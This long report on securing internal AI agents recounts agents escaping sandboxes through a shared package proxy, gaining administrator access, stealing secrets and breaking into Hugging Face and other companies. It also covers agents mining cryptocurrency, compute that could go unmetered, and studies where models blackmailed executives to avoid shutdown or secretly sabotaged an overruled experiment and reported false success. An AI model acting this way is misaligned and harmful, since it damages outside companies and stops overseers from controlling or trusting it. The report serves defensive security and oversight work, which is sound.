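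Anthropic now treats each allowlist entry as granting access to every function at that address. It fixed the Cowork problem by accepting only requests that carry the session's own token. Putting a code-hosting site on an internal agent's allowlist likewise permits uploads as well as downloads. If the agent only needs to download a library, the rule should allow downloads from that site but block uploads to any account there.

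Custom components also deserve more suspicion than standard ones. In Anthropic's experience, widely used hypervisors and container software held up, but the proxy it built to enforce its allowlist failed.

Many companies run a package proxy, an internal server that fetches software from the internet and keeps copies, so that they don't have to list outside package sites as allowed. Agents install packages from the proxy and never contact the internet themselves. The company can check downloads in one place, and builds keep working when an outside site is down.

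But a proxy can connect environments that the company meant to separate. Suppose sandboxes A and B have no link to each other and no internet access, but both can use a proxy that is connected to the internet. If A can save a file on the proxy and B can read it, the two can exchange messages. If either can make the proxy fetch an address of its choice, that sandbox can also reach the internet. With 1,200 sandboxes on one writable proxy, 719,400 pairs could communicate, although a network diagram would show no direct link between them.

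A safer proxy gives sandboxes read-only access and fetches only packages the company has chosen in advance. The company can also run a separate copy of the proxy for each experiment. This uses more storage and takes more work to maintain, but an agent that takes over one copy gains much less.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the problem to training runs in May and June. OpenAI had disabled internet access for many of these runs but let agents install packages from Artifactory, a package service it hosted internally. Many workloads used the same credential for it.

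On May 12, an agent that needed a missing file left a note on Artifactory asking other agents for it. Other agents found such notes and began using the package service as a message board. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents didn't need to exploit a vulnerability to do this because their shared credential already let them write files. By May 26, agents had also found a flaw that let them use Artifactory's internet connection.

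OpenAI's staff noticed parts of this several times. In late May, one team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet. On June 26, agents gained administrator access to Artifactory. The next day, a security tool flagged scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to a cybersecurity evaluation that was using Artifactory as a message board, but on-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't have to stop.

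Heavy use by the agents made Artifactory unavailable on July 4. Responders then discovered that somebody had administrator control of it, took it offline and rebuilt it without the shared credential. According to OpenAI, the leaders of that response weren't aware of the message board or its significance. They hadn't recognised that the server connected hundreds of sandboxes. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on July 7.

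Agents had internet access again early on July 8. The rebuilt service still accepted some writes without a login, so removing the shared credential hadn't stopped agents from leaving messages. Redwood Research, a safety research organisation that investigated the incident with METR, counted about 1,200 agents on the new message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents, which were all supposed to be fully isolated from one another, attacked Hugging Face.

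On July 9, an agent took control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to reach the internet. OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked the direct connection, as intended. The agent then reached the internet through Artifactory, a shared service, because the controls didn't cover that route.

From July 11 to July 13, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face announced an intrusion on July 16. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. OpenAI connected the intrusion to its agents on July 20, a day after an alert about activity on its own systems and twelve days after agents regained internet access.

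### Commands on OpenAI's own research computers

The alert on July 19 concerned a separate series of attacks on OpenAI's research infrastructure. Agents gained full control of a machine outside their containers and administrator access to a research cluster. They could then run commands there with almost no restriction. They also created connections that may have exposed part of the internal test system to the internet. OpenAI found no effect on customer data or its products.

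Agents from a different internal model found signing-key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to create a new administrator credential, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports. The material was in a part of Artifactory's storage that anyone on the network could read. Removing the earlier agents' accounts would not have been enough, because anyone with the key could create another credential.

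The monitoring tool raised its alert at 12:03 UTC. At 14:43, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. Responders began stopping the evaluation runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert. During the following night, they removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created.

In August, OpenAI adopted a stricter rule for the most serious alerts from its new monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions. On-call teams are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that such an alert is false. A similar response on July 19 would have stopped the runs about two hours before the agents read the secrets. OpenAI also says that the new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI tested the monitors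 on records of an incident it had already studied, so this estimate probably overstates how early they would catch a new one.

Outsiders have checked only part of this account. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three researchers worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only July 7 to July 13, which leaves out the compromise of OpenAI's own cluster. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) adds that the investigators couldn't query the model involved or directly access infrastructure data. It recommends continuous outside assessments that cover the restrictions on internal agents and whether agents can get around them.

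### OpenAI's August 2026 requirements

OpenAI first cut connections and then decided which ones to restore. On July 20, it began blocking all outgoing traffic from the research containers, and it later removed Artifactory from them. It also paused the use of frontier models in research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. By July 25, it had stopped all training and use of the research model that had driven the attack.

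According to OpenAI's technical report *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, 2026, workloads that run model-written or other untrusted code now need a stronger sandbox. So does software that a model could compromise through its output, such as a program that opens files the model has made. High-risk code has to run in sandboxes based on virtual machines.

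OpenAI designed the new network controls so that one compromised workload or supporting service can't, by itself, open a path to the internet or to other internal networks. The sandbox and the surrounding cluster enforce separate sets of restrictions, and further controls are meant to prevent a workload from changing its own network limits. High-risk workloads can't have internet access, directly or through another system, although some may use a service that holds cached copies of web pages.

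Two layers protect much better than one only if they fail independently. Suppose each has a 1% chance of failing during a year. If the failures are unrelated, both will fail in about one year in 10,000. But if a single flaw in a shared service can defeat both, the chance of both failing may be close to 1%. Removing shared services is therefore a security measure that belongs with the network rules.

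OpenAI also said it had removed potentially vulnerable shared services and reduced standing privileges. Reducing privileges limits what an agent gains if it breaks in anyway. On July 19, credentials on one compromised machine led to hundreds of secrets. If those credentials had worked only during a particular maintenance job, fewer of them would probably have been valid when the agents found them. OpenAI plans to use its own models to attack these boundaries regularly, since a later network change could reopen a path it has closed.

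OpenAI restored a limited way to execute code fairly quickly, then reviewed each workload separately to decide whether it could resume. Some resumed under the new controls, and others needed changes first. The strictest requirements apply to cyber-related workloads and to those involving Astra, a model that OpenAI thought might be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026) had already announced a pause on any internal use of Astra that didn't meet these requirements.

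On August 18, OpenAI was still defining and implementing parts of the new rules, and a significant number of Astra workloads remained paused. It was moving safety and alignment work to the new environments first. This order makes other researchers wait longer, but it keeps the security pause from delaying safety research the most.

In October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer said the company had introduced monitoring after "the Medicare breach" so that staff could stop training immediately if a model reached the internet in an unintended way, according to a news report quoted by Willison (2026).

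### Open internet access at Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude reached real systems without having to escape its test environment. Anthropic's outside evaluation partner, Irregular, ran the environments with live internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, Anthropic's prompt told Claude that it had none. Claude was looking for hidden information on fictional companies' systems, and when it reached real ones, it mostly treated them as part of the exercise.

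In the most serious case, four runs of Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose website had the same name as the fictional target. They obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. In the third, an internal test model scanned about 9,000 targets and compromised one company's application, but stopped when it concluded the target was real.

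The earliest of these incidents dates from April, but Anthropic didn't find any of them until July 24, so the open connection went unnoticed for at least twelve weeks. The two affected companies that Anthropic had reached by July 30 hadn't noticed either. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access and found six that led to break-ins. The larger figure is sometimes wrongly given as the number of times its models had unintended access.

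The failed boundary existed only in the prompt. Telling a model that it has no internet access doesn't disconnect it, and here it made matters worse by giving the models a reason to think that real systems were simulated. Anthropic now asks evaluators to phrase limits as instructions, such as "you should not access the internet", and to check that the sandbox is sealed before every evaluation.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By the end of August, it also blamed motivated reasoning and the models' willingness to take harmful actions for a narrow goal. Both explanations can be true, and closing the connection would have prevented the break-ins in either case.

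The company stopped all cyber evaluations on July 23. Before resuming internal evaluations, it moved high-risk tests to stronger sandboxes and added a classifier that blocks escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside evaluators that test unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards must now follow similar practices. By default, the test environment may connect only to the model's own interface, and the keys to that interface are kept outside the environment. Evaluators should also have the model try to escape under close supervision before the real test begins.

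Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* describes a very similar case, in which a sandbox setup error let Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 model reach the public internet, where it broke into a company and changed its internal systems. Willison (2026), in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, quotes Meta as saying that "a misconfiguration by Irregular" had given the model access. The News reports that Irregular told Reuters this was the "exact same" problem Anthropic had disclosed and involved no sandbox escape.

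It is unclear how long Meta's model had this access before anyone noticed. Ticong (2026) reports in *Meta AI Agent Exploited Third-Party Flaw During Cybersecurity Test* that the company was still investigating in early August and planned to publish more once it had established the facts. Irregular said it had no open issues and was preparing guidance on running such tests securely. Since one supplier's mistake affected two developers, each developer should run its own tests of a supplier's environment, even if another customer already relies on it.

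### Which internal agents Anthropic sandboxes

These evaluations ran on dedicated machines, away from Anthropic's sensitive systems, but its employees' agents need access to those systems to be useful. Anthropic says it applies "sandboxing or auto-mode classifiers" to the most autonomous forms of internal agent use. Some highly autonomous agents may therefore have a classifier but no sandbox, and the statement doesn't cover less autonomous agents.

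A classifier may approve a harmful command by mistake, but a sandbox with a closed network blocks the connection regardless of what anyone has approved. Anthropic's engineers wrote in May that auto mode is a layer of protection inside a sandbox, not a substitute for one. By that standard, Anthropic's option of using either one is too weak for agents that can reach important systems without anyone monitoring them.

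It can be reasonable to leave some agents outside a sandbox. An engineer who asks an agent to fix a broken development machine needs it to change that machine, not a sealed copy. For such tasks, the company can limit the agent's credentials and have the engineer stay present while it works. Leaving an agent outside a sandbox is much harder to justify when it runs overnight on a cluster. Anthropic's job-deletion incident involved this kind of agent, and its permission checks had already been skipped.

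Anthropic's clusters now block outgoing traffic by default, and internal services must verify each other's identity before they communicate. The company has also retired some shared services. Much of this began in April, before the evaluation incidents, because internal use of autonomous agents had outgrown the company's older access controls and monitoring. Anthropic typically runs its training and evaluation workloads in sandboxes separate from production.

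OpenAI's August rules apply mainly to research workloads and depend on whether the code is untrusted, while Anthropic's rule for internal agents depends on how autonomous they are. OpenAI's test is easier to apply consistently because an engineer usually knows whether a model wrote the code. Autonomy can increase during a task, for example if an engineer watches an agent for ten minutes and then leaves it running for six hours.

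### The cost of isolation

OpenAI says that meeting its new standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, models learn from scored attempts at tasks. OpenAI's largest planned run stayed on hold until August 28, and some smaller experiments remained paused after that, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). An OpenAI engineer told a security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*.

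Anthropic paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. During its earlier security effort, it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. Neither company has given a total cost for these measures, so their cost can't be compared exactly with the harm from the incidents.

Research still seems to have moved quickly despite the delays. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on September 6, reports that the company reached its goal of having an automated "research intern" by that month. Much of that work must have happened before the pause, so this is only weak evidence that the delays slowed research only a little, but it does suggest that a few weeks of delay were tolerable.

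Adding isolation late also created extra work. OpenAI had to inspect and move workloads one at a time because they already depended on services that it no longer trusted. A team that gives each new experiment its own package service from the start avoids most of that work. It still has to pay for extra machines, accept slower starts, and have somebody approve new connections, but it can plan for these.

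An agent has more reason to test its boundaries when its task is impossible, and isolation can make a task impossible by blocking files the agent needs. OpenAI's agents began misusing Artifactory when their tasks required files that they couldn't reach. The later cybersecurity evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Before closing a connection, the company should therefore supply the files the task needs and let the agent report that it can't finish. If one file is missing, the company should provide that file rather than open access to the whole internet.

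Most of these cases come from tests in which companies asked models to carry out attacks, with some safeguards switched off. OpenAI found that models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in its evaluation could drop more than 100-fold when it used the instructions and software from its public product. An ordinary coding agent is probably much less dangerous than the agents in July. But the message board started during training on routine tasks, one of which only needed a protein database file, so a rule that isolates only cybersecurity tests would not have covered that training.

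The simplest measures would have prevented much of the harm in these cases. Testing for an open connection before each run takes minutes and would have exposed the problem at Irregular. Making the package service read-only for agents would have stopped them from using it as their first message board. Stronger virtual machines cost more and would not have helped Anthropic or Meta, whose models used an open connection. They are still worth using when agents can find unknown flaws, as some of OpenAI's did in July.

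The agent working on the slow service could reasonably run in a temporary virtual machine with a copy of the repository, the packages it needs already installed, and access to one log service. Starting the machine might add a minute or two to a task that takes hours. If the agent needs a package that nobody expected, an engineer or an automatic check can add it without giving the agent access to the rest of the internet.

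## Allocating and accounting for compute

The temporary virtual machine for the slow-service task uses so little computing power that few companies would track it. A research agent can use far more. To test whether a cleaner dataset produces a better model, it has to train a model on that dataset, and even a small training run may occupy dozens of the company's scarcest chips overnight. Someone has to decide how many chips the agent may use, for how long and at whose expense.

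### Inference and experiments

An agent uses compute for inference and for any jobs it starts. *Inference* is the computation that produces the model's text, and so runs the agent itself. The agent normally gets inference from a shared service that hosts the model and counts tokens, the small pieces of text that the model reads and writes. For jobs such as tests, experiments or training runs, the agent may request processors from a cluster. The usual unit for this is the processor-hour, or one processor for one hour. In AI work the processors are mostly GPUs or Google's AI chips, called TPUs.

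A company needs separate limits for inference and cluster time. An agent that spends all night on one bug may use a lot of inference and no cluster time. Another agent may take a minute to write a short script that occupies 64 processors until morning, and a token limit wouldn't stop the script.

In the conference talk *How Google DeepMind Runs Agents at Scale*, Sawhney and Ballantyne (2026) say the lab's agents use so many tokens that managing quotas for each user or team has become important. The lab is also looking into mock TPUs, which would let engineers test an agent's software without using many hours on real ones.

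Sawhney noted that Gemma 4, a Google model with downloadable weights, is "effectively free from a quota perspective" because it runs on whatever GPUs or TPUs a team already has. Using it is a sensible way to save money, but it also means processors granted for experiments can run inference. An agent that had used up its tokens could start a downloadable model on the cluster and hand work to it without the shared model service counting or logging that work.

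### How a scheduler grants processors

A *scheduler* is the program that determines which jobs run on which machines, and when. Suppose a research agent needs 64 processors for 12 hours to train a small model on the cleaner dataset. Its request specifies the project to charge, the number of processors, the maximum running time and a priority.

The scheduler checks that the agent may submit jobs to that project, then checks the project's quota. A quota can limit how many processors the project uses at once, or how many processor-hours it uses over a period. A project limited to 64 processors at once, but with no monthly cap on processor-hours, could run them for all 720 hours of a 30-day month and use 46,080 processor-hours, 60 times what this job needs.

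Large jobs may also need a person's approval. If the company lets agents start any job under 100 processor-hours on their own, this one would need approval because it uses 768. The company has to count related jobs together, because otherwise the agent could split the run into eight jobs of 96 processor-hours each and start them all without approval.

The job then waits in a queue. Its priority affects how soon it starts, and on many clusters a higher-priority job can stop a lower-priority one and take its processors. An agent that sets its own priority could therefore disrupt other people's work while staying within its quota. Once the job starts, it runs in a sandbox, and the scheduler ends it after 12 hours if it hasn't finished.

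*Agent Compute Engine deep dive* (Venkatapathy and Jnagal, 2026) credits Google's early work on its scheduler, Borg, with reshaping how the company runs its internal workloads. *Large-scale cluster management at Google with Borg* (Verma, Pedrosa and colleagues, 2015) describes how teams bought quota at a particular priority, with high-priority quota costing more. Borg immediately rejected a job if its team lacked the quota for it, but every user had unlimited quota at the lowest priority, where jobs ran only if the machines had room. *Borg: the Next Generation* (Tirmazi, Barker and colleagues, 2020) later described a free tier whose jobs incurred no internal charge.

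A free tier uses idle machines and lets people try out ideas without asking for a budget. It is riskier when agents use it, because no manager gets a bill for their jobs and so nobody has a financial reason to ask what the jobs were for. A company can keep the free tier but require every job to have a named owner and cap the total compute that agents may use.

For paid jobs, the company usually charges the team of whoever started the agent, or the owner's team if the agent runs on its own behalf. If ten agents share a service account, the bill can't show which one used the processors. Charging controls usage only if someone reads the bill, and a team that uses a million processor-hours a month is unlikely to notice an extra 768.

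Subagents need a different rule for compute than for permissions. A main agent can give forty subagents the same read access without any of them gaining more access than the main agent has. Compute gets used up, so the subagents' budgets can't total more than the main agent's. If the main agent has a budget of *B*₀ and gives its subagents *B*₁ to *B*ₙ, then *B*₁ + … + *B*ₙ ≤ *B*₀.

Suppose instead that every new subagent gets a standard allowance of 10 processor-hours. If an agent starts five subagents, each of those starts five more, and so on for four levels, there will be 780 subagents with 7,800 processor-hours between them. At the DeepMind talk, an audience member asked how many levels of subagents could run in Antigravity, Google's software for coding agents, and neither engineer could give a number. The number of levels would matter much less if the whole group shared a single budget.

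### What research agents have received

Koray Kavukcuoglu, who heads Google DeepMind, said on the lab's podcast that agents control some of its compute. moon.fm (2026) lists the episode, *Gemini and the path to AGI*, under November 19. According to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement*, he said that agents already control part of the compute for developing the next generations of Gemini and use it to run experiments. *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the agents choose the experiments and manage the budgets for them.

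Google hasn't disclosed what percentage of the compute the agents control. Faisal points out that the podcast also doesn't cover which experiments the agents may run, when a person has to approve one, or how often people review the work. Without these details, "control" could mean that agents choose the order of experiments people have already approved, or that agents can use a large amount of compute for anything they like. The percentage alone wouldn't settle this, since even 1% of a leading lab's compute could be thousands of processors.

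Kavukcuoglu also said that the lab was still far from full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems would develop each new generation without people. He told the Financial Times that the company does not intend to abandon human supervision completely. Faisal's claim that the agents' share should grow is plausible, but it comes with no figure or source.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes research agents at Anthropic that tried to reduce ten faults, including deception and sycophancy, in small open models. The agents proposed training methods and data, and tried to improve several safety benchmarks at once without making the model much less capable. Their best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't trained for, in longer test conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

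This work requires experimental compute, because the only way to tell whether a training method works is to train a model with it and test the result. The published results show how much the models improved, but not how many processors an agent could use at once or whether a person had to approve larger runs. Small models use little compute per run, so a developer can allow many runs without giving an agent anything close to the compute for a frontier model.

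Compute also affects how to interpret the result. Chen and colleagues found that the agents' best method outperformed ideas from experienced researchers, and that starting from human ideas didn't help the agents. An agent with enough compute to try 100 variants and keep the best has an advantage over a person whose idea gets one attempt, so a fair comparison has to give both the same compute budget. Testing the winner on a new benchmark guards against a lucky score on the old one, but it doesn't correct for unequal budgets.

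OpenAI has run agents on a much larger scale. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) that about 10,000 OpenAI agents took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. If all of them ran the whole time, they used 880,000 agent-hours, or about 100 years of one agent running continuously. In August, Anthropic had about three times as many agents running at any one time.

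Agent-hours can't be converted into processor-hours without more information, because one processor may serve many agents that mostly wait for results, and one agent on a hard problem may keep several processors busy. It's also unclear from the two published figures whether the agents had a spending limit, or who could have ended the run if it had lasted 880 hours instead of 88.

### What an agent could do with spare compute

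An agent that can use processors without anyone noticing can do work that nobody has approved, such as searching for software flaws or training a model of its own. If it had also obtained the company's model weights, it could run copies of itself outside the service that logs and monitors the official copies. This is one form of the "rogue deployment" that METR considered plausible at the four companies it assessed. An agent without the weights could still run a downloadable model, which would be less capable but just as hard to detect.

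Spare compute is common because teams request enough for their busiest days. If a project has a quota of 256 processors and uses 200 on average, an average of 56 sit idle, or 40,320 processor-hours over a 30-day month. An agent that used only idle processors wouldn't delay anyone's work, so no colleague would complain.

Staff who watch the clusters are more likely to notice sudden heavy use than steady light use. When Ballantyne joined Google and asked how to tell when a job was using too much, a colleague replied, "Oh, they'll tell you." A team monitors the clusters around the clock, looks for spikes and asks people to stop particular jobs. This works well when an engineer starts too many jobs by accident, but an agent that ran four processors steadily for a month would cause no spike.

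Agents have already used training machines for work that nobody requested. *Let It Flow* (December 2025), which introduced the agent model ROME from a team affiliated with Alibaba, reports one case. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the team's training servers, including attempts to reach internal systems and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The researchers first suspected a misconfigured network or an outside attacker.

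The violations recurred at irregular times across several runs. The researchers compared the firewall alert times with their training records and found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code. In one instance, the agent opened an encrypted connection from a training machine to an outside address, which could have let someone outside control the machine. It also diverted GPUs from training to cryptocurrency mining. Its instructions did not ask for either action. The researchers described the behaviour as a side effect of reinforcement learning with tools.

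The matching records are good evidence that the agent's own commands caused the traffic, but weaker evidence of why it mined. An agent gains nothing obvious from cryptocurrency during a training task, and it may have been copying scripts from its training data. The paper doesn't report how many processor-hours the mining used. Whatever the reason for the mining, the company lost the use of those processors, and it learned of the loss from a firewall rather than from its compute accounts. Mining software has to contact an outside network, but an unapproved training run can stay entirely inside the cluster, where it would not have set off the same alert.

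Agents can also take compute from one another. In August 2026, Anthropic described agents that ended rival agents' processes in a shared workspace. Agents that share a pool of processors have a reason to do this, because an agent whose job is waiting can make room by stopping another agent's job. Separate quotas remove much of that reason, since an agent no longer gains compute by doing so. A company should also let each agent end only the processes it started. Otherwise, an agent could still stop the wrong job by mistake, as may have happened when a sub-agent deleted many jobs on Anthropic's cluster.

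### Comparing approved and metered use

The basic check for unapproved work is to compare the compute people approved with the compute the machines supplied. For the invented training job, the researcher approved 64 processors for 12 hours, or 768 processor-hours. If the cluster's meters show 830 for the project, the company has to explain the extra 62 processor-hours, about 8% of the approved amount.

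The scheduler's records may explain most of the difference. Perhaps the first attempt crashed after half an hour and restarted, and the processors took another 15 minutes to become free after the job ended.

| | Calculation | Processor-hours |
|---|---|---|
| **Metered** | | 830 |
| **Approved** | 64 × 12 | 768 |
| **Difference** | 830 − 768 | 62 |
| **Crashed first attempt** | 64 × 0.5 | 32 |
| **Slow shutdown** | 64 × 0.25 | 16 |
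| **Still unexplained** | 62 − 32 − 16 | 14 |

The remaining 14 processor-hours could be two processors running for seven hours. That costs little, but a small unapproved program might use the same amount, so the company should find out which processes ran on those machines. It should take the figures from the scheduler and the machines, because an agent's own account of its jobs may leave out an unapproved one.

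A company can't investigate every small gap in its compute accounting by hand, but ignoring differences below 1% on a cluster of 100,000 processors would let nearly 1,000 processors run full-time without an explanation. A fixed limit per project, such as 10 processor-hours, would catch more, but crashes and slow shutdowns would cause many false alarms. If software automatically matches each process to an approved job, people only have to look at the processes without a match.

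This comparison also misses work done inside an approved job. If the agent had used eight of its 64 processors for mining, as the ROME agent used some of its training GPUs, the meters could still show 768. The company must therefore also check what the job produced. Training on the remaining 56 processors should take about 14% longer or complete fewer steps in the same time. A slow network could cause a similar delay, so a shortfall is a reason to inspect the job's processes but doesn't prove misuse.

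Google DeepMind has some of the records needed for such an investigation. Sawhney described an internal web tool that lets engineers inspect each request to an agent, down to the individual model calls. A separate store records the steps coding agents take, so engineers can find where an agent began to loop or went wrong. Engineers could also use these records to trace an unexplained job to the agent that started it.

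Outside reviewers could also check the accounts. Charnock and colleagues recommend giving reviewers access to a company's infrastructure, staff and documents, and report that the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to hosting such reviewers. They also suggest that reviewers could eventually check whether companies are keeping to agreed limits on the pace of AI development. Reviewers would probably need the scheduler's records and the meter readings to do this, because a company's own summary could omit jobs that its accounts missed.

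### The compute cost of monitoring

Monitoring agents also uses compute. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring system uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors, although the figure varies a lot between workloads. Classifiers first examine the model's internal activity at every token. They pass possible problems to automated investigators, which use more compute and examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the full sequence of events. A workload with many possible problems is therefore likely to take more compute to monitor than one with few.

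The 20% applies only to inference, not to all the compute an agent uses. Suppose the agent in the invented example used 100 processor-hours of inference to plan the experiment and study the results. Monitoring it would take about 20 more, which is just over 2% of the 888 processor-hours the whole task would use.

Reinforcement learning would take more compute to monitor because the model being trained produces many attempts. If generating those attempts took 600 of the 768 processor-hours, monitoring them would add about 120. At the same rate, monitoring all 10,000 of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes agents would have used as much inference as another 2,000 agents.

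Monitoring can also make compute use harder to account for. If the company charged monitoring to the same project, the 62 processor-hours used to monitor 310 processor-hours of inference would explain the entire gap in the example. Someone might accept that explanation without checking it and miss an unapproved job. The company should record monitoring separately so that it can compare the hours spent on monitoring with the hours of inference monitored.

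For models at least as capable as Sol, OpenAI requires this monitoring during all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools. It requires monitoring of Astra whenever that model uses tools. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that the company hasn't said what share of its total compute this covers. Outsiders therefore can't calculate the total overhead. If monitored inference were 30% of all compute, the overhead would be 6%. thezvi quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying the company had "shifted a lot of compute" to alignment research and the monitoring systems.

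A spokesperson said that OpenAI would not pass the cost on to customers. Within a company, the choice of whose compute budget covers monitoring can affect safety. If monitoring comes out of each research team's own quota, a team that is short of compute has a reason to run its agents in ways the monitors don't cover. Using a central budget for monitoring removes that reason.

Monitoring is hard to justify by the compute it saves alone. Over a year, monitoring that uses 20% of a workload's inference takes as much compute as more than ten weeks of the workload's normal use, so avoiding one two-week pause like OpenAI's would not make up for it. The better argument is that monitoring may prevent a break-in at another company or the loss of model weights, harms that processor-hours don't measure.

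A quota limits what an agent can do before monitoring leads to a response. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its system detecting a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff are then expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm a false alarm within up to 30 minutes. In that hour, an agent with 10,000 processors can use 10,000 processor-hours, compared with 64 for an agent with 64 processors.

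### Fixed quotas and budgets that agents manage

Sawhney said that DeepMind's heaviest users have to stop when they have used too much compute, and called this approach "kind of brute force." With a fixed quota, nobody needs to trust the agent or understand its plans, because the scheduler rejects further jobs once the quota is used up and the company knows the most it can lose.

A fixed compute quota can stop an experiment an hour before it would have finished, and it applies equally to promising and poor ideas. Suppose an agent has 20 ideas to test, and each full test runs on 64 processors for 12 hours, or 768 processor-hours. Testing all of them takes 15,360 processor-hours. If the agent can recognise 15 weak ideas after two hours and stop those tests, the total falls to 5,760. An agent that manages its own budget could therefore save 9,600 processor-hours, while a person who checked the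 results only in the morning would save almost none.

This is a good argument for letting agents divide up a compute budget, but not for letting them set its size. The agent in the example only needs permission to stop its own tests and start the next ones. Any of the 9,600 processor-hours it saves that are still unused when the task ends should return to the shared pool. Otherwise, a very efficient agent will build up a large reserve with no assigned purpose.

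People find it harder to review a series of decisions about using compute than a single request. Each of 20 experiments may look reasonable even if together they pursue something the researcher never wanted. Google DeepMind addresses this mainly by keeping its agents' reasoning readable. According to Faisal, the lab does not reward the agents' chains of thought during training, so that people can read what an agent intends before it acts. OpenAI's earlier research, cited by The Next Web, found that models can learn to hide their intent, and leaving the reasoning unrewarded gives them less incentive to do so. But Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has warned that a model's reasoning does not always accurately reflect its motives. Readable reasoning also helps only if a person or a monitor reads it before the experiments start.

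Quotas and budgets can both fail gradually through repeated increases. When a quota blocks urgent work, someone raises the quota, and few people ask to lower it once the work is finished. A budget can grow if an agent reports that it needs more and a busy researcher agrees each time. Every increase should therefore expire when the experiment that required it ends.

For most research agents, a developer could set a fixed compute budget for each task and let the agent divide it among experiments. A person would approve any unusually large job and any increase in the budget, and the agent would not have permission to change its quota, its priority or the usage meters. The agent could then run hundreds of small experiments overnight without asking anyone, but it should have to wait for a person's approval before training a model close to the company's best, however much of its budget remains.

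## Applying insider-threat controls to agents

An agent with credentials, permissions, a machine and a compute budget can misuse its access much as a trusted employee can. Employers have long dealt with this problem in people. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53) includes controls for screening staff, dividing sensitive work, monitoring unusual account use and disabling the accounts of high-risk individuals. Guidance from CISA and from the CERT Division at Carnegie Mellon University also advises employers to address insider threats from the hiring stage, watch for unresolved grievances, and expect careless insiders as well as malicious ones.

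The Frontier Model Forum notes that agents inside an organisation can also pose insider threats. NIST plans versions of its catalogue of controls for single agents, groups of agents and AI developers. But in October 2026 its project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, offered an outline only for predictive AI, so developers still have to decide for themselves how each control applies to an agent.

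### The 2025 study of models as insiders

*Agentic Misalignment*, a study that Anthropic published in June 2025, strongly influenced the idea of a model as an insider. The researchers gave 16 models from several developers a harmless business goal, access to a fictional company's email, and the ability to send messages without approval. In the best-known scenario, the model read that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. The researchers counted how often the model threatened to reveal the affair to prevent the shutdown.

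Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. In other scenarios, models leaked confidential designs to a competitor or cancelled an emergency alert that would have saved an executive's life. No model used blackmail when there was neither a threat of replacement nor a conflict over goals.

The researchers deliberately left the model few other ways to reach its goal and put the compromising information where it would find it, so these rates don't estimate how often agents would blackmail someone in real use. Anthropic knew of no such case in real use at the time. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those where it stated that it was in a test. A model's good behaviour in an obvious test is therefore weak evidence that it will behave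 well at work.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) says that Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. The follow-up study looks for new failures in simulated workplaces, and one of its scenarios closely resembles an internal agent's job. In it, Gemini 3.1 Pro worked as a research agent on a fictional project at Google DeepMind and objected to an experiment that would remove part of a model's ability to describe its own states. The project lead overruled it. The agent then secretly altered the training run so that the removal had no effect, and reported that the run had succeeded. It admitted this only when the lead asked specific questions about what the run had used.

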